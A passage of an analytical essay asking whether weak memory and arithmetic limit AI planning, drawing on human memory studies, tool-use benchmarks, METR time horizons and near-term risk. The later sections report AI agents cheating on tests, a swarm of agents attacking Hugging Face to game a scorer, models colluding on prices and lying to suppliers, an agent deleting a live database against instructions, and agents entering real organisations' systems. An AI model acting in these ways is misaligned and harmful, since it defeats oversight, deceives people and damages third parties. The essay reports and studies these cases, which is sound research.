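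The plan can also fail because someone forgets that one customer is at home only before noon, even if the sums are correct. So the shop needs a few dependable facts and figures at particular moments, as the access reading implies, and it doesn't matter to the customers whether the £562 came from a manager's head or the till.

### People as the test case

The internal reading is a claim about all planners, so one counterexample would refute it, and people are a good candidate. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* describes two estimates of working memory, the information a person can hold in mind at once. George Miller put the limit at about seven items. Nelson Cowan later put it at about four chunks, or meaningful groups, so the 12 digits 911 007 101 123 may count as only four chunks. The limit also varies with the material, from around eight digits to one or two shaded cubes.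 When experimenters stop people from silently repeating the items, the limit is about three chunks, according to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*.

Most people need paper to multiply two four-digit numbers, but people with this limit still plan weddings and build railways with the help of lists, calendars and calculators.

A critic could reply that people make up for a small working memory with a good long-term one. Amnesia tests this reply, and the results are mixed. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes several patients with severe amnesia who also seemed unable to imagine their own future. One of them, known as HM, answered "whatever is beneficial" when asked what he would do the next day. Another, KC, had such widespread brain damage that memory loss may not have been the only cause of this difficulty.

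*The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* reports that patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, still do well at working out a hidden rule for sorting cards. They do worse at a gambling game in which players have to learn which of four decks pays best in the long run. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that such patients failed to learn to prefer the good decks even without a pause between choices, so a pause doesn't explain the failure.

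This gives some support to the component reading. People may imagine future events partly by using memories of past ones. But drawing on memories in this way is a different ability from recalling a list without mistakes, which is where language models most obviously fail.

External aids can replace some of what patients have lost. *Technologies to Support Community-Dwelling Persons With Dementia* reports that a randomised trial of NeuroPage, a pager that sends reminders, found significantly fewer failures of both memory and planning. Most of the patients had brain injuries. The pager probably didn't restore their memory, since *Google Calendar*, a case study of a man with severe memory problems, found little evidence in earlier research that memory can be restored.

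There is less evidence about acalculia, the loss of the ability to calculate after brain damage. *A new clinical tool for assessing numerical abilities in neurological diseases* says that its effect on everyday life is still unclear. Even if patients with acalculia did plan badly, arithmetic might not be the reason. *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances* explains that some people lose the ability to calculate because of damage to language or attention, and poor attention could also spoil their plans. Patients with acalculia may not be able to fall back on rough estimates. *The role of the intraparietal sulcus in numeracy* reviews eight people with damage to a left-brain region involved in handling numbers. Four could still both estimate and calculate, and the other four had trouble with both.

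The opposite pattern, good test scores with poor planning, is well documented. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* describes an accountant, EVR, who lost parts of both frontal lobes in surgery. His IQ stayed above 130, but he could no longer do his job properly, and even fairly simple tasks took him hours. Such patients can often describe a sensible course of action but then fail to follow it.

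*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes. They played a game in which the first player to get four pieces in a row wins, and did worse than 30 healthy people and eight patients with damage elsewhere. The researchers fitted a model of search to each player's moves and found that the ten patients looked fewer moves ahead and more often overlooked important patterns on the board. The board was always in view, so the patients didn't have to remember the position. The groups were small, but the result suggests that planning requires abilities a calculator doesn't provide, such as looking ahead and noticing what matters.

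Brains and language models differ too much for us to predict a model's behavior from these cases. But the cases show that a planner can plan adequately with a tiny working memory and poor mental arithmetic, which is enough to reject the internal reading. They also show that good scores on tests of separate abilities don't guarantee good planning.

### Otto's notebook

A model that uses a calculator may still be doing the planning itself, though a critic might object that it isn't. The best-known argument for counting outside aids as part of a person's mind is in *The extended mind* (1998), where Clark and Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook guides Otto as memory guides Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude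 that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he nearly always consults it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, trusts it automatically, and accepted each entry when he wrote it down. They are less sure that the last condition is necessary. Not everything a person could look up counts. They treat calculation the same way, so a calculator that is always there when someone needs it is part of that person's basic equipment for thinking.

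One objection is that a notebook is too easy to lose, and that real thinking uses only what we can take anywhere. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also fail at times, through sleep or drink, and that what matters is whether the information is usually there when needed. Another objection is that ink has meaning only because people interpret it, while a thought has meaning in itself. That may be a good reason to deny that Otto's belief is in his notebook, but it doesn't make him more likely to get lost.

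We can answer the question about planning without settling whether Otto's beliefs extend beyond his brain. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim that a constantly used calculator may be part of someone's thinking from the more contentious claim that beliefs can lie outside the brain. The access reading requires neither claim, because a plan works or fails regardless of what we count as part of the planner.

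A weakness of the example that matters more here is that Otto trusts his notebook automatically, so he won't catch a wrong entry. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and walks to the wrong street because he trusts his notebook in the same way. This automatic trust is also part of what makes the notebook work like a memory.

### Knowing when to calculate

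Twin Otto's mistake points to what is probably the critics' best reply, that a planner has to notice when a calculation is needed, write down the right things and recognise a wrong result. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) similarly argues that tools mask unreliability and that a model should decide when to use them based on its sense of its own uncertainty.

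Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested how models decide whether to use a tool. Seven models answered questions without a tool, with a required tool, and with an optional one. The tool was either web search or a calculator. Access to a calculator did more harm than good for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. It used the calculator on 97% of a set of word problems with large numbers and got 2% right. When the researchers let it use the calculator on only 20% of the problems, it got 14% right.

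GPT-5.5 made subtler mistakes. On questions that asked it to describe people and things, it scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search and 0.85 when it could choose whether to search. Picking the better of the first two answers to each question would have given 0.94. That figure overstates how much better choices about searching could help, because GPT-5.5's answers vary at random and picking the better one afterwards also benefits from luck. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 512 tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

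The open models seem to contain more information about their own limits than they act on. A small classifier reading the models' internal values was usually better than the models' own statements at predicting whether they needed a tool. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) calls this mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". Neurologists use nearly the same phrase for patients like EVR, though the causes may be unrelated.

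*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice wrong results by giving 14 models a code interpreter and secretly changing the numbers it returned. The milder version of the test multiplied or divided each number by up to two and reversed its sign half the time. On problems they could solve alone, the models gave the altered number as their answer 33.5% of the time. The rate ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer to 60.2% for GPT-5.4 nano.

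In many of these failures, the model noticed a problem but accepted the wrong number anyway. When one large Qwen model accepted a wrong number, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 96% of the time and the correct number 64% of the time. Six models accepted 40% of wrong results from the interpreter, but under 2% when the same numbers came from the user. The two set-ups differed in other ways, including whether the models had a tool at all, but the models were evidently able to reject more of the wrong numbers. Telling them to verify conflicting results lowered the 40% to 30% without making them less accurate when the tool was right.

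Real calculators almost never return half the right answer, so the study doesn't show how often agents go wrong in practice. A more likely problem is that the agent enters the wrong numbers or that a database returns an old price. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The agents also reported problems in 27% of trials in which nothing was wrong.

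Developers can also hand over part of this judgement. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) added a monitor that compared agents' claims with the tools' output and flagged what the agents needed to correct. Correct recoveries from tool faults rose from 46% to 56% of runs. Runs that ended in a made-up answer fell from 17% to 11%, but many failures remained.

The critics are therefore right that access to tools isn't enough. But with this reply they have changed their premise, and now claim that planning depends on good judgement about memory and calculation. Failures at long multiplication in a single pass are little evidence for that. Critics need tests of agents with tools, and models differ widely on those tests.

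### Marcus on human error

In another reply, in Communications of the ACM, Marcus concedes that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but says this is why we invented calculators and computers. He argues that a general AI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a machine, so it shouldn't be excused for forgetting to "carry the one" just because people sometimes do. He adds that people often fail for lack of memory, which shouldn't be a problem for a system with gigabytes of it.

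This is a reasonable standard for machines we want to rely on. A payroll program, for example, should be more accurate than a tired clerk. But the standard doesn't show that a system with human weaknesses can't plan, since people plan despite them. The point about gigabytes is also weaker than it sounds, because a model with plenty of storage may still lose track of changes in what it has read.

His appeal to calculators even supports the access reading, because people became more reliable by using machines, without getting better at mental arithmetic. Models can use machines too, by writing code, but Marcus wrote in June 2025 that this "is not reliable" either, and the tests from 2026 suggest that this is still true of many models. That objection is about the models' judgement, though, and no longer depends on how well they do arithmetic themselves.

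### Separating access from judgement

The three conditions that Wu and colleagues used could be adapted to whole plans. A researcher could give an agent several hundred problems like the shop's deliveries, first without tools, and then with an optional calculator and notebook. In a third condition, software would work out the total for every plan the agent considered and keep all the facts in view. The software must not suggest plans or pick out the important facts, or it would be doing some of the planning.

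Suppose the agent solved 40% of the problems without tools, 55% with tools of its choice and 80% with full support. Dependable arithmetic and memory would then add 40 points. The agent would have gained 15 of these by using the tools on its own, and missed the other 25 through poor judgement about when and how to use them. Its failures on the remaining 20% of problems would be of another kind, perhaps more like EVR's.

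The researcher should also vary how close the plans come to the budget. If arithmetic errors cause the agent's failures without tools, most of those failures should occur when a plan's total is within a few pounds of the budget. If the agent fails just as often with £300 to spare, something else is causing the failures.

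## Strategic planning in open-ended tasks

Strategic planning means planning over long periods in an open setting, where some facts are missing and other people respond to what the planner does. In the formal tests, by contrast, a model was given every legal action, the whole starting position and an exact definition of success. Suppose the owner of the furniture shop asks an agent to "get the business into better shape by next Christmas". The agent first has to find out what she means, because higher profits and fewer late deliveries may need different plans. It also lacks facts such as how many people in the next town want a new table. If it cuts prices, the shop across the road may cut them too. If it signs a lease in January, it may find out only in the autumn that this was a mistake and have to change the plan.

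When important facts are missing, a good first step may be to find them out. Say a lease on a second shop costs £20,000 and brings in £50,000 if demand is high and nothing if it is low, and the chance of high demand is 40%. Signing straight away is worth 0.4 × £50,000 − £20,000 = £0 on average. A month's market stall costs £2,000 and would show whether demand is high. If the owner rents the stall first and signs only if demand is high, the plan is worth 0.4 × (£50,000 − £20,000) − £2,000 = £10,000 on average. A classical planner would never rent the stall, because it is designed for problems where the whole state is known. The arithmetic in this example is easy, but thinking of the stall and estimating the 40% are hard.

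A benchmark of solvable puzzles can't settle whether models plan well in open-ended tasks. Gemini's results on the 360 planning tasks show that it can often find a path when one exists and the rules are complete. They don't show whether it would notice that a goal was badly chosen or out of reach, because the test included no such goals. A low score on puzzles also doesn't prove that a model would fail at open-ended work, where plans rarely have to be flawless and a planner can often recover from a bad start.

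### What a time horizon measures

METR's time horizons, discussed earlier with Toby Ord's failure-rate model, are the most widely quoted measurements of agents on long tasks. METR studied long tasks because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

METR pays professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to agents with tools, six times each, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs, the usual form of such a curve is

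chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work for two hours.

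*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, but later corrected a mistake that had raised the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an uncertainty interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

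The 80% horizon is much shorter. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives it as four hours for Mythos Preview. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, that makes β equal to 1, and the curve predicts:

| Time a person needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |

An agent's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, partly because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent reaches an 80% success rate only at lengths where there are few tasks it always fails. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would require many more very short tasks.

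These tasks test some of what strategic planning requires. METR's typical long task is like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent has to keep track of its work and revise its plan. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. However, METR's tasks have clear instructions, a program scores the result, and usually nobody is working against the agent. METR calls the tasks "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

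### Readings at the limit of the test

METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. To find where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, the researchers need some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to locate that point precisely, so a handful of results can move it by days.

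This happened with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. Its estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
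| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR (2026) considers none of these measurements robust. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals. When it cheated, the model solved a different problem from the one its instructions described. Poor memory or arithmetic can't explain this kind of failure, because finding a way around a task often takes a good deal of memory and arithmetic.

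The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 16 hours could mean seven hours or 37.

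On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of tests that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles every 3.6 months.

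Models did worse on the open-ended tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those of a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The newer models' rating is hard to reconcile with the claim that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could meet the bar without being useful. Either way, the models' weakness was in deciding what was worth testing, and a calculator doesn't help with that.

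### Thirty-two steps through a network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures sustained action with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten.

By the basic formula for compounding errors, three successes in ten attempts would mean that the agent eventually got past each step 96.3% of the time, and six in ten would mean 98.4%. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be luck.

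The attack was a long task with a clear goal, and the agent had to discover most of the facts about the network as it went. That makes it a better test of planning under uncertainty than a puzzle that gives all the information at the start. But the network had no defenders who noticed the agent and changed their tactics, so the test doesn't show how the agent would cope with an opponent. The counts alone also don't show whether the failed attempts ended because the agent lost track of what it had found or because it kept pursuing an approach that wasn't working.

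### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program for running software written in JavaScript, and its command-line version has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The original had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

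Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full draft took about two days. None of that code worked at first, and the copies then spent about 12 hours on about 1,600 errors that kept it from compiling. They spent most of the remaining time getting Bun's existing tests to pass.

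The agents needed little memory of their own. Before the translation started, Sumner and the model spent three hours working out how to translate common patterns, and the model wrote the results into a guide. Other agents made a table of how long the program needed to keep each piece of data. Later agents could consult both documents, so none had to remember what the others had decided. The tests contained over a million checks and didn't depend on the program's language. An agent could therefore find out within minutes whether a repair had worked, whereas the shop owner with a new lease has to wait until autumn for feedback.

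Sumner made the strategic decisions. He chose to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, to keep the structure of the original, and to try the process on three files first. He then watched the agents for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing a workspace began running commands that undid one another's unfinished work. Each command made sense for an agent working alone, but none of the agents allowed for the others. Sumner told them to stop using such commands and gave groups of agents separate workspaces. Later, some agents wrote long comments to justify workarounds instead of fixing the underlying fault, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

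The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, for instance, code inside a certain kind of check always runs. The compiler leaves the similar Rust check out of the finished program, along with any useful work inside it. A bigger context window or better arithmetic would not necessarily prevent these faults, because they come from missing a difference in meaning.

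Sumner has an interest in the story because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model. But the result is public. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the released version of Claude Code, which includes Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust files. He concluded that the new version of Bun was running on millions of devices.

### Agents that organised themselves

In the Bun project, a person set the goal and divided up the work. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did both without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from over a thousand transcripts. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

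On 8 July, OpenAI started a test of hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. One of these agents set up a message board that others found, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve.

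The agents divided the work among themselves. One acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Others passed on parts of their assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to this coordinator. Agents used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to avoid interfering with shared equipment. Some ran experiments that could help only other agents, and risked failing their own tasks by doing so. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone.

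This is strong evidence that current agents can pursue a distant goal. Nobody gave them a plan, most of the facts were hidden, and the work went on for days after the first participants had met. Agents came and went, but their findings stayed on a shared board where new arrivals could read them, so poor recall in any single agent mattered less.

The agents' strategy was much less impressive than their organisation. They spent much of their effort trying to get round a check on how they had obtained their answers, which they had inferred from a published description of the test. The scorer made no such check. Although the agents ran experiments on the scorer, they failed to test this important assumption and were still working on the supposed problem when the period under investigation ended. They also got into conflicts, and their coordination sometimes broke down. Activity against Hugging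 Face fell sharply on 12 July, after the runs of all the attack's main coordinators had ended and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer.

The Bun agents and the Hugging Face agents both worked on programming-heavy problems, where models perform best. Running a business gives a model fewer clear signals than programming does.

### A year of selling snacks

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built Vending-Bench to see whether a model can run a simulated vending-machine business for a long time. The original paper, *Vending-Bench* by Backlund and Petersson (2025), describes runs in which models misread delivery dates, forgot orders or got stuck in irrelevant complaints from which they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so a lack of room in the context window was probably not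 the main cause. A model that wrongly concludes that a delivery has arrived can go on to make decisions that would be sensible only if it had the stock.

The second version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent manages stock, orders and prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it, and the score is an average over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses the fee for ten days. A year's fees come to $730, so an agent that does nothing will run out of money. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Payments are final, so the agent can't undo a bad purchase.

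A run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, but the agent can see only about 69,000 at a time, and the software removes the oldest text. An agent that makes money over the whole year must therefore get most of its information about earlier months from notes, reminders and records, which fits the access reading.

In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs put three models into the same simulated market, where they could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models started coordinating prices when they learned their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*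 (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

An agreement on prices is a standard problem in game theory. All the sellers earn more if everyone keeps the price up, but each can earn more still by undercutting the rest, at least until they respond. A good strategist has to predict what rivals will believe and for how long. Winning by repeated deception may be evidence of that skill, or it may need much less foresight. A model that takes the most attractive step each day could agree to a minimum price because agreeing has no immediate downside, then cut its price the next morning because that sells more drinks. Since both strategies would produce broken promises, researchers would have to check whether the model was already preparing to undercut its rivals when it made the agreement, and whether it held back when breaking a promise would cost it more later.

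The result also depends on the rivals continuing to make deals. People who lost money to a partner would probably remember, and a strategy that beats two other models over a year could fail in a town where people tell each other who treated them badly.

A real business has gone less smoothly. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes a shop that a language model ran in a project with Anthropic. The model could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but the first phase lost money because its mistakes added up and customers exploited its discounts. Giving a discount to anyone who asks shows poor judgement about other people's motives, but the other mistakes are harder to classify. The second phase went better, but it introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so it doesn't show which of these the first phase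 had lacked. If the extra tools made the difference, that would suggest the earlier problems were with memory and calculation, but the newer model could have fixed almost any weakness.

### Ordinary computer work

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can carry out tasks on a computer, and the score for full completion was 20.6% in June 2026. This is low compared with the Bun translation, but by the same formula, an agent would score about 20% even if it got each of ten necessary parts right 85% of the time. Under this measure, an agent that forgets to save the last file gets the same result as one that never understood the request.

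The score also doesn't show why an agent failed. The agent might copy a figure wrongly from one window to another, which is a memory failure, or add up a column incorrectly when it should have used the spreadsheet's own function. It might click the wrong button, which is a perception problem unrelated to memory, arithmetic or sorting. Or it might do everything correctly but stop too soon. Each of these failures would call for a different remedy.

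### Judging a research result

Research is closer to strategic planning than most agent tasks, because nobody knows the answer in advance and the researcher must decide which question to pursue. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

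If the agents had mainly lacked memory or arithmetic, their engineering should have suffered too, since it involves long programs and many numbers. This suggests that their main weakness was judgement about what to test and what the results meant. However, two papers are a small sample, and authors who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. The result agrees with METR's November tests, in which models also did worse when someone judged whether the work was worth having.

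OpenAI has released figures on a much larger set of tasks that its own researchers gave to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates these success rates for work done without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Naam uses this kind of data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. By his estimate, the 80% horizon on real research tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

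Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is plausible. If the two October figures are treated as success rates at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, fitting the kind of curve METR uses gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This extends the curve far below the task lengths in the table and leaves out Naam's adjustments, so the close match is partly luck. The 50% horizon is eight times the 80% horizon, twice the ratio for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. At OpenAI, task length is therefore a weaker guide to whether an agent will succeed.

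Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that required code for running finished models. Monitoring may take hours, but an agent that knows which numbers to watch has few decisions to make. OpenAI's figures don't show how many of the failures came from lost information, faulty calculations or bad decisions.

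Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam says an expert who knew the project well might be up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a factor of ten, a factor of about three remains at OpenAI, which messier goals could easily explain. His claim that progress is much slower on real work than on benchmarks is less secure. Researchers may hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would make the success rate at a given task length understate the improvement. Even so, that rate doubled in seven months for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones.

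Agents can also speed up research without being able to plan it. Naam reports that METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's own index of model capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. Outsiders can't check how much of this came from agents' decisions and how much from people with faster assistants, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

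## What the weaknesses mean for near-term risk

The critics' fourth premise is that serious harm in the next few years, say until 2030, would need general planning. That period is short enough for present weaknesses to matter, but it leaves time for several new generations of models. The premise is true of only some harms. Taking power from people would probably need years of planning, but a model can wipe out a company's records with one command.

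### Four kinds of harm

| Kind of harm | Who plans it | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accident by an agent with access | Nobody | Take one damaging action that its permissions allow |
| Misuse | A person | Supply the parts that the person can't do alone |
| Harmful action by an agent with its own aim | The agent | Keep working towards the aim for hours or days, often around obstacles |
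| Lasting loss of human control | One or more AI systems | Gain power and keep it for years while people try to take it back |

Only a lasting loss of control clearly requires strategic planning by the model, and not in every case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control by handing one decision after another to AI systems that do the work more cheaply, even if no system planned that outcome.

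An agent needs some planning to pursue its own aim, but much less than a takeover would require. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their aim for days and got into the company's systems despite their poor strategy.

### When the mistake is the harm

Suppose the furniture shop's agent has permission to delete old records. If it loses track of whether it is working on the test copy of the database or the live one, it can erase every open order in a single step. Such an accident requires no planning, and better state tracking would prevent it. The critics' first premise is therefore a reason to expect more harm from accidents.

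In July 2025, *Fortune* reported, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of a project belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data.

Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from testing and everyday work. In one type of case, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Some of the cases in the report involved US government agency websites. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but submitting a form takes one click, and the damage depends mostly on which form it is.

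Some more serious cases are harder to classify because they combine weakness and skill. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models reached the internet during tests of hacking skills and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, passes on a critic's complaint that Anthropic said in a letter to Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked that back. If a model mistakes a real company for part of an exercise, the mistake can lead to damage because the model is otherwise capable, so weaknesses alone don't prevent harm.

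Developers can make accidents rarer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. But the number of accidents also depends on how much work agents do. If accidents per task fall to a fifth while the number of tasks grows tenfold, the number of accidents doubles. In late September, OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-6 Astra's safety documents to describe "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

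The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likewise says that because agents act with less supervision, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. According to the report, current methods reduce failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes uses.

### When a person supplies the plan

When someone misuses a model, that person chooses the goal, decides on the steps and notices when something has gone wrong. The model's weaknesses protect others only if they affect the parts of the task that the person can't do alone. For example, a model that couldn't run a business for a year might still write 500 convincing letters for a fraudster.

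The best experiment on this is a randomised trial in biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

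This is evidence that a chatbot didn't turn beginners into competent virologists in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished that the study could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. A combined estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

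The low success rates in both groups suggest that the main obstacle was a lack of practical lab skill. A model with perfect memory and arithmetic would not have removed that obstacle, so the result is weak evidence for or against the critics' premises. No trial of this kind with models from 2026 appears to have been published.

### One success among many attempts

How much a model's errors protect people depends on how a harmful task fits together. Take a plan with five steps, each with a 30% chance of success. If every step has to work, the plan succeeds 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If the five steps are separate attempts at the same thing and one success is enough, the result is completely different:

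chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

The 30% success rate is realistic, since Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's entire simulated network attack in 30% of its attempts. Much lower rates are enough if an attacker can make many attempts. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 63%.

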